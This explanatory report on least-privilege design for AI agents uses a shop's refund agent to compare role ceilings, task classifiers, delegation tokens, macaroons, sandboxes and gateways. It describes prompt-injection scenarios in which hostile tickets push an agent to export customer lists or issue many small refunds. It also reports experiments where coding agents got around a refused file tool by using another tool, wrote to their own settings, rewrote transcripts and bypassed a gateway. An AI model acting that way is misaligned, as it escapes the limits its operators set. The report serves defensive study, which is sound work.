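| What the agent gets | Average exposure left | Share closed | Test tasks missing a needed permission |
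|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Role ceiling and task classifier | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |
| The same, with prohibitions | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

The prohibitions added nothing here because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan applied them directly to the role ceilings, they reduced three departments' exposure by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In the data department, 28 tasks lost web access because the role also included reading uploaded files, although none of those tasks needed to read one.

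### What the two percentages measure

Limiting the agent to the employee's role removes 27.9% of the exposure, leaving an average of 22.35 out of 31 over the test tasks. This result depends on how TechCorp defined its roles. The engineering role's ceiling has an exposure of 26, and the legal role's has 16. A company with one narrow role for each kind of work would remove more of the exposure without any classifier.

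The baseline also makes the reduction look larger, since a company that already uses roles would not give every agent all 15 permissions. Noyan gives a better comparison for such a company, in which the classifier still removed 78.3% of the exposure left by the role ceiling.

The score rises with every permission the system removes, including permissions the task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Suppose the shop rates reading tickets at 1, reading orders and editing customer records at 2 each, and refunds, email and exports at 3 each, for a total of 14. The broken mug task doesn't need record editing, email or exports, and removing them cuts the exposure by 8/14, or 57%. If the system also removes the permission to issue refunds, the score rises to 79%, but the agent can't refund the mug.

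In Noyan's figures, the classifier left 4.85 points of exposure, of which an average of 0.53 came from permissions the tasks did not need. The other 4.32 points were necessary, so a classifier that removed only the unneeded permissions could cut exposure by at most about 86%. The actual score of 84.4% is close to this limit, but part of it came from removing permissions that tasks needed. Adding the role ceiling to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 percentage points, all from two tasks that lost a permission they needed.

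### Why a fifth of the tasks lost something they needed

The classifier alone removed at least one necessary permission from 21% of the test tasks, and adding the role ceiling raised this to 23%. Noyan favoured refusals over excessive grants, because a missing permission gives an attacker nothing. Small errors also add up, since most tasks needed two to four permissions and a task fails if any one is missing. If a task needs three permissions and the classifier grants each one 92.5% of the time, independently, the agent will get all three only 79% of the time.

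Before running the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for deployment: fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a necessary permission, and average precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks really needed, averaged here over the 15 types. No setting met both conditions. The recommended one reached a precision of 0.915, but too many tasks lost a necessary permission. Stricter thresholds raised precision to 0.941 but left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed. Looser ones cut that share to 16% but lowered precision to 0.832.

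A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not solve the problem. Working from six examples, it left 11% of tasks short, but its precision was only 0.842. The most useful change was to have a fixed list of approved cases control external email instead of the classifier, which raised precision to 0.940 and cut the share of tasks left short to 18%. The remaining errors were spread across twelve permissions, so no other single rule would have fixed them.

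Noyan attributes many of the unnecessary grants to permissions that are too coarse. `database_read`, which covers both harmless and sensitive tables, accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. The shop would have the same problem if "read orders" covered both a parcel's status and a customer's full purchase history.

The labels are uncertain. One reviewer checked 60 of the 600 requests and, on about a third of those, disagreed with the labelling model about at least one permission. Their agreement was 0.917 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. The September paper cites 0.967, which Noyan calculated after the same reviewer had read the model's justifications and settled the disagreements. Some of the apparent mistakes in the test may therefore be reasonable differences about what a task needs.

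A single author produced all of these results, using synthetic requests from one invented company. The classifier was trained and tested on the same six departments, so its performance on a new department is unknown. The results support the claim that predicting permissions can remove much more excess access than broad departmental roles do, but they do not justify using this classifier to enforce permissions, which Noyan's own standard also rules out.

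### When the task description is hostile

Every request in the test was legitimate. Noyan warns that a classifier can grant too much access if an attacker influences the text it reads, and he has not yet measured how often this would happen.

The danger is greater for the shop than for TechCorp because the refund agent's task description is a message from a stranger, while TechCorp's tasks come from employees. A customer could write that the mug arrived broken and that support must export the customer list to check for other victims. If a classifier labels the export as necessary, it has followed a prompt injection, even if the agent's own model would have ignored it.

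The role ceiling then limits the damage, because the classifier can grant exports only if the agent's role includes them, however it classifies the message. The ceiling added almost nothing to the score on legitimate tasks, so anyone judging it by that score alone would remove the layer that matters most when the classifier fails.

The shop can also ask the customer to pick a category instead of classifying the customer's message. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that natural language alone is inadequate for setting permissions, and proposes converting it into structured rules that people can inspect. The chat window could offer "damaged item", "delivery question" and "change of address", and code could look up the permissions for the customer's choice. A dishonest customer could still choose the wrong category, but would get only the permissions the shop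 had listed for it.

### Smaller roles and separate roles for writing

Defenders of roles can reply that departmental roles are badly designed for agents. Guidance that Microsoft published in July 2026 recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner, and roles that match discrete tasks instead of teams or organisation charts. Its examples include "Read-only knowledge retrieval" and "Create a draft ticket". Microsoft sells identity software, and the guidance includes no measurements. But the reasoning is sound, and Noyan's figures support it indirectly, because the narrower legal ceiling closed three times as much exposure as the engineering one.

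A separate role also keeps the agent's permissions from growing by accident. If the agent shares the support role with staff, it gains every permission later added for them. Microsoft describes a similar pattern, in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role, later asks it to fix the problems it finds, and adds write access without reconsidering the design.

Narrow roles work less well when one agent does many kinds of work. The shop could create one role for refunds, one for delivery questions and one for address changes. Something must then choose the role for each ticket, which is the same prediction Noyan's classifier makes, but with fewer possible answers. If the agent's model chooses, injected text can influence the choice. Giving the agent all three roles at once would recreate the broad role.

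Microsoft also recommends separate roles for reading and writing, with extra approval for deletions, exports and privilege changes. An agent that investigates complaints could then read orders but not alter them. Noyan notes that write permissions allow lasting changes and impersonation, while read permissions mainly expose data to theft. For example, an agent that can read orders and send email can leak addresses without altering any records.

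Microsoft advises checking the combined effect of an agent's roles, because roles that are each reasonable can be dangerous together. Separation of duty is an established way to do this. The shop could forbid any session in which the agent can both read orders and send email. But the agent could read an address in one session, then switch roles and include it in an email in the next. To prevent this, the harness would have to start the second session without the text from the first. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents, which instead keeps a history of the session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions.

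### A role as the outer limit

The two methods can be combined if the role sets the maximum permissions an agent may ever have and the task determines which of them it has now. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* and Noyan recommend this arrangement. In Microsoft's version, the agent has a minimal baseline role and receives any further permissions just in time, only for as long as the work takes.

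In the RBAC model, Ferraiolo and colleagues already wanted dynamic separation of duty to ensure that permissions did not outlast the duty that required them. They add that organisations had generally ignored this "for reasons of expediency". With agents, it takes less effort because software can adjust permissions at the start of every ticket.

Noyan's system has a weakness: it predicts permissions only once. An agent investigating a software fault may need to read the ticket, then the source code, and then run a program to reproduce the fault. The initial request doesn't show all of this, so the system must either interrupt the agent or grant nearly the whole role at the start. Rashidi describes a design called PORTICO that issues a permission for each subtask and withdraws it when that subtask ends.

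Developers can also train agents to grant less access. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a main agent divides work among subordinate agents and decides what each may use. In one example about a disputed land boundary, a trained model gave its image, survey and legal analysts narrower access than the untrained model did, and the agents still completed the task. This training helps avoid waste and accidents, but it gives weaker protection against a compromised main agent, which could ask for more access. Noyan keeps his classifier separate from the agent for this reason.

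A company that doubts the predictions can start with what Noyan calls observe-only mode, in which the agent keeps its full role and the system logs each tool call that the classifier would have refused. After a month, the shop could see how many legitimate refunds enforcement would have blocked. But the agent's access remains as broad as before until the shop switches enforcement on.

### Which agents need more than a role

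A dedicated role is enough for the fixed-workflow version of the refund agent, because the shop can tell from the code which three permissions it needs. The permission to refund stays available throughout, but the model cannot use it directly. If the program later also handles address changes, its code can switch to another role on that branch.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows that found 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. These workflows are automated jobs whose steps developers write in advance, so their requirements can be read from the code, but developers evidently still grant more than the code requires.

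A model-directed agent can call any tool in its role at any step, so a mistaken or manipulated model can use permissions the task doesn't need. If the agent handles only refunds, a role with three permissions has little to remove, and limits on the order and amount matter more than dividing the role further. If it handles all the shop's support tickets, it needs permissions that change with the ticket, which just-in-time tokens can provide.

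Open-ended agents benefit least from this method, because their tasks may grow to need most of the role's permissions. Noyan argues that even then some permissions can still be withheld, such as posting messages during a debugging task. How broad the role is matters most for these agents, since the role may be the only firm limit left once the task has expanded.

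## Whose authority does an agent use when it acts for someone else?

Roles and tokens limit which operations an agent may perform, but an agent usually performs them at someone else's request. The refund agent reads messages from customers, who are not allowed to issue refunds or see each other's orders. If it uses its own permissions to do whatever a customer asks, the customer gains powers that the shop never granted.

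### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. The name comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy recounts the incident in *The Confused Deputy*, with some details changed.

A compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. It collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in the same directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

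Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and SYSX held other sensitive files. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. The compiler was meant to use its own permission to write the statistics and the user's permissions to write the debugging output, but it had no way to indicate which it was using. Engineers added a system call to "switch hats" between the two, and soon found that some programs needed more than two.

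Hardy's solution is a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user who can't write to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler.

### Prompt injection as borrowed authority

Suppose the refund agent holds the shop's full support role and receives another hostile ticket, whose sender reports a broken mug and tells support to email the customer list to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, the agent fails the same way the compiler did.

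| | Compiler | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who lacks the authority | A user who can't write to the billing file | A customer who can't export the customer list |
| What that person supplies | A file name | The text of a ticket |
| Whose authority the program uses | The compiler's own | The agent's own |
| Result | Debugging output replaces the billing records | A stranger receives the customer list |

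Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection the same way, as untrusted content that borrows a person's authority. They note that, unlike in the compiler's case, a model's response to text is probabilistic, the authority comes from several people and programs, and the hostile request is buried in a document or message. These differences make the agent harder to repair. The compiler handled the user's file name at known points in its code, where engineers could attach the user's permissions. A model reads the shop's instructions and the customer's message as one sequence of tokens, and its tool call doesn't show which of them prompted it.

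An agent that holds several capabilities at once can be a confused deputy even in a system built strictly on capabilities. If it has one for order 1042 and another for the customer list, injected text can cause the model to use the wrong one. Surapani and colleagues argue that the problem cannot arise in such a system because there is no unrelated authority for untrusted text to exploit, but an agent with several capabilities can have such authority.

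Protection is better if the harness chooses the authority. The harness could read orders with the customer's own login, which covers only her orders, and use the shop's authority only for the refund. The request in the ticket for the customer list would then fail, because neither credential covers it. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces capabilities throughout.

### Three ways to act for another person

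Suppose Maya, a support worker, asks the agent to clear the morning's tickets. The agent can use her credential, use its own account, or act on her behalf with both of them named.

| Arrangement | What the payment service receives | Can a later reader tell the agent from Maya? | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed credential | Maya's identity | No | Maya's |
| Agent's own account | The agent's identity | Yes, but the record doesn't show that Maya asked | The agent's |
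| On Maya's behalf | Both identities | Yes, and it shows whom the agent acted for | Depends on the shop's policy; ideally only those both hold |

Borrowing a person's credentials is the easiest option to set up, but it hides the agent. If the agent refunds the wrong order, the payment service's records show that Maya did it. The service also can't treat the agent differently from a person. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* illustrates this with an imagined medical portal, where an agent logs in with a physician's basic credentials. The portal gives it every patient record, including a video that the text-only agent can't process. The agent bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the physician overlooks a standard caveat that the agent had not used all the information. If the portal had a record of the agent's limits, it could have requested a human review.

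Giving the agent its own account makes it visible but recreates the compiler's problem, because the account needs every permission that any user's request might require. A trainee who isn't allowed to issue refunds could then have one issued by asking the agent.

A service that receives both identities can check both. In *CAPMAS*, a design for multi-agent systems, Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) argue that an action should use only permissions that every participant in the chain holds. If Maya has all six support permissions and the agent has three of them, the agent can use those three for her. When acting for the trainee, it could not issue refunds.

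This rule does not work when a customer deals with the agent directly. Customers are not allowed to issue refunds, so the agent could never refund anyone. The refund has to use the authority of the program's owner, here the shop, as the compiler's statistics did. The shop must therefore decide for each operation whether the agent is acting for the customer or for the shop.

### Exchanging one token for another

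OAuth has a standard way to name both the user and the agent. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines *token exchange*, in which a client trades one token for another that suits the next service. It distinguishes *impersonation*, in which the agent uses the user's identity and the service can't tell them apart, from *delegation*, in which the agent keeps its own identity.

For Maya's tickets, the exchange would go as follows:

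1. The harness sends the authorization server a `subject_token`, which represents Maya, and an `actor_token`, which represents the refund agent. It also names the payment service and the scope it wants.
2. The server validates both tokens and checks whether the agent may act for Maya. Her token can include a `may_act` claim that names the agent as an eligible actor.
3. The server issues a new token in which `sub` is Maya and `act`, short for actor, is the agent.

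If the agent passes the refund to a *sub-agent*, another agent that handles part of the task, a further exchange nests the earlier actor inside the later one:

```
{
  "iss": "shop-auth",
  "aud": "shop-payments",
  "scope": "refunds.create",
  "exp": 1791374700,
  "sub": "maya",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "refund-agent" }
  }
}
```

Read from the outside in, the payment sub-agent is acting now, the refund agent acted before it, and the work is for Maya.

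Jones and colleagues leave much of this to the people who configure the server. The actor token is optional, and a request without one can only produce impersonation. Even when a request includes one, the server may issue a token that doesn't name both parties. The standard also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. The exchange creates no lasting link between the two, so revoking Maya's original token doesn't necessarily revoke the refund token derived from it.

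The earlier actors in the chain are listed for information only. The payment service must base its decision on the top-level claims and the current actor. If the shop distrusts a particular agent, the payment service can't refuse a request on the grounds that the agent appears earlier in the chain. The shop would have to block the agent at the exchange where it was the current actor.

*AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, objects that token exchange leaves no record of the chain of authorization. This overlooks the nested `act` claims, though the objection holds wherever a server omits them. In an individual draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) makes the milder and better supported criticism that deployments represent actors inconsistently and depend on private conventions. The draft proposes fixed meanings for three fields: `client_id` for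 the registered program, `sub` for the person or organisation that authorises the action, and `act.sub` for whoever carries it out.

### The principal hierarchy

Even Maya's small task involves more parties than are named in the token. Surapani and colleagues (September 2026) arrange these parties in five layers, which they call the principal hierarchy. The right-hand column applies the hierarchy to the shop.

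| Layer | Principal | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user or data subject | Maya, who asks for the work |
| 1 | Operator or deployer | The shop, which sets the refund policy and provides the credentials |
| 2 | Orchestrator agent, which plans the task | The refund agent |
| 3 | Sub-agents | An order checker and a payment sub-agent |
| 4 | Tool endpoints | The ticket system, order database and payment service |

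Legitimate authority starts at Layer 0 and should narrow as it passes down, within the limits that Layer 1 sets. A customer who chats with the agent directly is at Layer 0 and can pass on only her own access.

Information often travels in the opposite direction from authority. The agent is allowed to read the ticket system, which supplies text written by strangers. Surapani and colleagues therefore separate two records. A *delegation graph* shows who gave authority to whom, and a *provenance graph* shows where information came from. Deciding whether to allow an export of the customer list requires both, because the agent may have permission to export it even though the request came from a ticket. In practice, provenance is hard to establish because the model has mixed the ticket with everything else it read. To be safe, a harness could treat every call the agent makes after reading a ticket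 as influenced by it, but this would stop some legitimate work.

### How authority drifts over several hand-overs

In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the agent passes to a finance sub-agent without specifying that the user's task was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment service makes the payment. The service cannot detect that an email prompted the payment or that the user asked only for a summary.

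Surapani and colleagues call this *authority drift*. By the time a request reaches a tool, the permission behind it is broader, harder to attribute or longer-lasting than the one the user granted, and each of these changes has a different cause.

Authority broadens when a sub-agent inherits all of its parent's permissions. A sub-agent that only summarises a document doesn't need write access, but it will have it if the harness gives every agent the same credential.

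When an agent summarises a person's instructions for another agent, it can leave out who gave them and what limits they set. Maya might tell a refund agent, "Refund damaged items, but leave anything from the spring sale to me." The refund agent could shorten this to "refund order 1042", and the payment sub-agent would never learn of the exception. If the sub-agent's credential identifies only the program that runs it, the credential won't show that it is acting for Maya either.

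An agent can also keep authority it no longer needs if its token remains valid after the task ends. Surapani and colleagues add that even during the task, a call that is valid as the first step may not be valid as the fiftieth.

Recording both names does not always show which task an action came from. If Maya gives the agent two tasks at the same time, every token names Maya and the refund agent, whichever task it serves. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs can't separate such tasks. Its example has six actions across Google Drive, Slack and Confluence, spread over two traces, which are records of linked operations. The logs fit both a division of the actions into two tasks by trace and a different division by tool.

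The proof assumes that no log entry contains a task identifier, so it shows that systems need one but doesn't show that adding one is difficult. Mishra and Sharad say a session number is not enough, because retries create several sessions for one task and sub-agents create more. They propose attaching a delegation identifier to each action as it happens, and recording which delegations arose from which others. An investigator could then find everything done under Maya's request, including by sub-agents, but could not tell whether she would have wanted it.

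### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

With token exchange, an agent must contact the authorization server each time it needs a narrower token for a sub-agent. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. Engineers call this narrowing *attenuation*.

A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions and one signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the key and the message can recompute the code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the key. Each signature serves as the key for the next:

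```
sig_0 = HMAC(K, id)
sig_i = HMAC(sig_(i-1), condition_i)
```

K is a root key that only the issuing service knows. Suppose the order database issues a macaroon that allows any operation on orders, and the refund agent needs a sub-agent to check one delivery date. The harness adds three conditions to the macaroon before giving it to the sub-agent.

| Step | Condition added | New signature | What the macaroon allows |
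|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | sig_0 = HMAC(K, "t-8841") | Any operation on any order |
| 1 | operation = read | sig_1 = HMAC(sig_0, "operation = read") | Reading any order |
| 2 | order = 1042 | sig_2 = HMAC(sig_1, "order = 1042") | Reading order 1042 |
| 3 | time < 12:05 | sig_3 = HMAC(sig_2, "time < 12:05") | Reading order 1042 until 12:05 |

The sub-agent receives the identifier, the three conditions and sig_3, but none of the earlier signatures. When it sends a request, the order database uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with sig_3. It then checks that the request meets every condition.

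To remove the time limit, the sub-agent would need sig_2, which it can't calculate from sig_3. If it deletes the condition and keeps sig_3, the recomputed signature won't match. Adding "order = 1043" doesn't widen access either, because every condition must hold and no order has both numbers.

This protection works only if the sub-agent can't get the earlier macaroon some other way, such as by reading it from a file through a shared command shell.

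A macaroon can also require proof from another service. The shop could add a condition that the ticket system must confirm that ticket 8841 is still open. The agent would then have to get a second macaroon, called a *discharge*, from the ticket system and send it with each request. A discharge can be valid for as little as a few seconds. Once Maya closes the ticket, the agent can't get a new discharge, so its access ends with the task instead of at a time chosen in advance.

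An important disadvantage of macaroons, as Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge, is that only the issuing service can safely check them. Checking a macaroon requires its root key, and anyone with that key can alter the conditions. The chain also doesn't identify who added a condition, because any holder can add one.

Veski and colleagues compared their macaroon-based design for agents with token exchange. Their design made delegation operations 30 times faster, halved the associated delay and used as little as a third of the bandwidth. It avoids a request to the central server at every hand-over, but services still need that server to verify the finished macaroon.

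### Authenticated delegation and what followed

Token exchange can name the parties involved, but it doesn't necessarily narrow their authority. Macaroons do narrow authority, but they don't identify who passed it on. Several proposals for agents try to both identify the parties and narrow their authority.

In January 2025, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposed that an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has the permissions it needs. The proposal extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the related standard for logging users in. As Veski and colleagues summarise it, the design has three tokens. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and describes its model and limits. The third, which the user signs, links the other two and specifies the permitted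 actions and the expiry time.

A person could also issue separate credentials for different parts of their life. For example, a service could then refuse to let an assistant use work documents to fill in a personal form.

Later designs mostly address what happens after an agent passes work on. Veski and colleagues describe two of them. OIDC-A adds a list of every delegation step to the token. Agentic JWT identifies an agent by a checksum of its prompt and tools, and requests a new token for each step. Veski and colleagues criticise this line of work for needing a central server at each hand-over.

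*AIP* and *AgentCap* (2026) record the chain of delegation in the credential itself. According to *InterSAGE* (2026), which compares several such designs, AIP's tokens combine identity, narrowed authority and a record of origin in a chain that holders can add to but not otherwise change. In *AgentCap*, the delegating agent signs each link, and a request for more authority than the parent has is invalid by construction. The verifier checks each link's signature, whether it stays within the parent's authority, and whether it has been revoked. Rules also set which types of agent may delegate to which, and how many times.

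Revocation is harder when agents share helpers. If Maya and a colleague use the same order checker, ending Maya's task should not interrupt her colleague's. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that revokes single links in the delegation graph and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent path of authority remains valid.

These designs agree on the main points, but Surapani and colleagues caution that this is an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. The designs also depend on the shared vocabulary that services still lack, since a payment service can't enforce "spring sale excluded" unless it can interpret the phrase.

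### What a narrowed token still allows

Attenuation limits the damage a misled agent can do, but the agent can still misuse the authority it has left. The order checker above can't read order 1043, even if a misleading ticket leads it to try. But it can read order 1042, which contains a customer's address, and could repeat that address to someone who shouldn't have it. Every signature would still be valid and every condition met, just as when an agent with a narrow refund token refunds an intact mug.

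The choice of conditions can also be wrong. Veski and colleagues point out that a macaroon can't determine which permissions a request warrants. Their system predicts these from the user's words before any agent starts work. It found all the necessary permissions for about 90% of test queries, and cut unnecessary permissions by 99.5% compared with giving agents everything the user had. Roughly one query in ten therefore started without all the permissions it needed, much like the tasks to which Noyan's classifier gave too few.

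The prediction's timing matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose the refund agent starts with a token that covers the whole support role, reads the hostile ticket, and then delegates the export to a sub-agent. It could give the sub-agent a token that only allows exporting the customer list once, within five minutes. A verifier would accept that token because it is narrower than its parent. But if the harness removes the export permission before the model reads any tickets, no later delegation can restore it.

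## Where should permission checks be enforced?

A permission restrains an agent only if some component refuses requests that exceed it. The shop could put its $50 refund limit in the model's instructions, in the code of `issue_refund`, in a harness check that runs before every tool call, in a gateway on another machine, or in the payment service. An agent can get past the limit much more easily in some of these places than in others.

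### Three criteria for a check

In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a *reference monitor*, a component that checks every access a program makes to a resource. He set three criteria for it, which Li and colleagues apply to agents:

- The program cannot bypass the check, so every relevant access goes through it.
- The program cannot tamper with the check.
- The check is small and simple enough for people to verify that it is correct.

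The table applies these criteria to the refund limit.

| Where the $50 limit sits | Can the agent bypass it? | Can the agent tamper with it? | Can a reviewer verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, whenever the model doesn't follow it | Yes, injected text can override it | No, its effect depends on the model |
| `issue_refund` tool | Yes, if another tool can reach the payment service | Only if it can edit the tool's code | Yes, it is a few lines |
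| Harness, before every tool call | Yes, if one call can start further actions | Only if it can edit the harness or its settings | Partly, since a harness is a larger program |
| Outside gateway or sandbox | Not if it is the only way out | Not without breaking into another system | Depends on its size |
| Payment service | No, every refund has to reach it | Not without breaking into the service | Yes, if the shop can see the code |

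A limit written in the prompt meets none of the requirements because the model reads it in the same input as the customer's message. Developers can train a model to rank the shop's instructions above text from customers, and Li and colleagues rate such training as partial protection against bypassing. But injected text can still override the limit, and nobody can inspect a neural network to confirm that it will always comply.

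Li and colleagues rate hooks more favorably, as safe from both bypassing and tampering. Hooks are functions that a harness runs before each tool call. However, in their own experiments, all three agents they tested could write to their own settings files when approval prompts were switched off. They did not show that the agents then adopted the new settings, but a hook that depends on such a file is only as secure as the file.

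In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) say that checking permissions inside the agent's own process is the most common approach and structurally the weakest. Such a check can fail along with the program it constrains, and the same team changes both under the same pressure. Oswal and Cadeddu build a product that enforces rules outside the agent, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They also criticise ordinary network rules and gateways, which allow or block a connection but usually don't examine what the agent sends over it. For example, a rule that lets the agent reach the payment service would allow both a $34 refund and a $3,400 refund.

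Every refund goes through the payment service, whichever tool sent it, so a limit on amounts is hardest to bypass there. But if another company runs the service, the shop may be unable to add rules to it. The service also can't block actions that don't go through it, such as the agent reading an address in the order database and emailing it to a stranger.

### What agents lack compared with an operating system

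Li and colleagues extend the comparison from individual checks to the whole agent in *Ring-0 by Default*. Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged level, where the core of an operating system runs. They argue that a typical agent is similarly privileged, because whatever the model outputs runs with the user's full authority.

Researchers took 116 functions and protections from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature.

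| Result | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over with essentially the same behaviour | 11 | Reading files |
| Present, but its protection depends on the model or on a check that another path avoids | 26 | A file-location rule in a single tool |
| Missing | 65 | A memory limit for each task |
| Present, but works differently | 14 | Resuming a session, which restores text and not the program's state |

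They also mark nine items as new problems specific to agents. One is the token, which is both a computing resource and a charge on a bill. Most of the missing items are protections, such as separate privilege levels and limits on resources. Only four of the 11 items that carried over are protections, all at the boundary between the agent and its host machine.

The count makes the comparison look more precise than it is. It gives a missing debugger the same weight as missing privilege levels, and 84 of the verdicts rest only on Li and colleagues' analysis of documentation and design. "Missing" means they found no counterpart.

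Their thirteen experiments on coding agents tested 25 of the items, chosen because the documentation did not make clear whether code or a prompt enforced a boundary. Each run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet, and all three agents used the same model. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, which showed what the harness would block regardless of the model's choices. In others, the model chose the tool calls, with five runs for each condition. Sixteen results matched the earlier analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed a verdict from missing to partly present.

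Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, even with approval prompts off. But checks like this one did not apply to the agent's other tools, and in all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file outside the folder using another tool. In four of those runs, it did so after the file tool had refused. This required only a model with a task to finish and another tool available, with no injected instruction. Network access had the same gap, since the tools for fetching web pages checked destinations and other tools did not.

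Sub-agents had the same access as their parent agents in all 45 runs that tested this. Two of the three agents could also rewrite their own transcripts.

The results apply to particular product versions running without a user present. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extended down to 57% even when all five had the same result.

Coding agents can have a boundary around the whole process, and the experiments do not show otherwise. Codex's shell sandbox is one example. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox blocks network access by default and lets commands write only to the active workspace. The operating system applies these limits to the running command, so the agent can't avoid them by choosing a different command.

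### A sandbox with a decision at every exit

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that moves the checks outside the agent's environment. Each job runs in its own small virtual machine, which has no network card and can exchange data with its host only through a few channels, which Ghosh calls doors. At each door, a separate program called the signer, which the agent cannot reach, decides what may pass and signs a record of the decision.

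If the shop ran its refund agent in such a box and put the payment service on the list of allowed hosts, a refund would go through these steps:

1. The agent sends its request through a door to a proxy on the host, which also serves as a credential broker.
2. The proxy looks up the payment service's network address. It refuses private and internal addresses even if they are on the allowed list.
3. The signer decides whether its policy permits the connection.
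4. The proxy connects to the address it has just checked and confirms that the encrypted connection names the right host.
5. The proxy replaces the agent's placeholder with the real key, in one header only, and forwards the request.

If the agent tries to reach a host that isn't on the list, and the signer allows it, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. Changes to files leave the box as a *patch*, a list of proposed edits. The signer approves or rejects every file before the system writes any of them, and files that control later automated jobs need explicit consent. If the signer stops responding, no new command can start and no new connection can open.

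Ghosh ran 13 scripted checks on real hardware, and all passed. The test took 28.5 seconds, including downloading the software image and starting the machine. The checks confirmed, for example, that the system refused an internal cloud address and blocked a secret that the test had placed in the wrong header. Each check covered one representative case. Nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent instructed to escape, and Ghosh has not measured how much delay the signer adds to each connection.

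The system is difficult to bypass but harder to verify. It contains about 25,600 lines of code, not counting tests, the signer or the virtual machine software. Ghosh fed malformed input to its components and found nine faults, six of them in the proxy. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the record showed the right one. Ghosh fixed all nine, but a check can still give the wrong result even if an agent can't avoid it.

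The isolation also removes functions that some agents need. The box allows only web traffic, runs only on Linux hosts with hardware virtualisation, and cannot resume after it stops. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes in general as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

The signer cannot observe most of what happens inside the sandbox. If an agent runs a script containing a hundred commands, the signer records one decision about the script, plus decisions about anything that crossed the sandbox boundary. The system also does not check what the agent sends to an allowed host. It would let the refund agent connect to the payment service and would not block a refund of $3,400. In Ghosh's demonstration run, the signer's default rules flagged and allowed all 39 connections, so the flag could not help a reviewer pick out a suspicious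 one.

### A gateway that reads the arguments

A gateway can check the amount or recipient if every tool call passes through it in a readable form. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes such a gateway, which runs on a machine the agent has no credentials for. Each user signs their messages with a secret key. When the agent requests an action, the gateway looks up who sent the most recent verified message, checks whether that person's role allows the tool, and then checks the arguments. If a customer writes a ticket that claims to come from the shop's owner, the agent gains no extra authority, because the customer can't produce the owner's signature.

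Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks adapted from recorded agent incidents. The models that completed all eight tests refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any model. As Kodathala acknowledges, this follows from the test's design, because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners and the attacker was not the owner. Still, the outcome no longer depended on the choice of model.

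A second test, on banking tasks, shows more clearly how a gateway can interfere with legitimate work. The gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. This rule blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. The two models had already resisted the attacks without the gateway, so it prevented no successful attack in this test. User signatures did not help, because the calls prompted by the hostile text came through the authorised user's own session.

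Evaluating the policy took at most 0.03 milliseconds, compared with more than a second for a call to the model. Sending each request to another machine would add time. If all requests are blocked whenever the gateway is unavailable, a gateway outage also becomes an outage for the agent, a drawback that Oswal and Cadeddu report from their system.

A gateway's larger weakness is that it controls only the calls that reach it. When Kodathala tried two agent programs with their built-in shell, file and web tools enabled, the model used those tools to perform the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. He recommends disabling the overlapping tools, blocking every other network route, and keeping credentials on the gateway so that a call outside it has no key.

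### Why forty small refunds pass

Suppose an injected instruction leads the refund agent to issue forty refunds of $49, each on a different order. Each refund is below the $50 limit, so a check that evaluates each call separately approves all forty, wherever it is enforced, and the shop loses $1,960.

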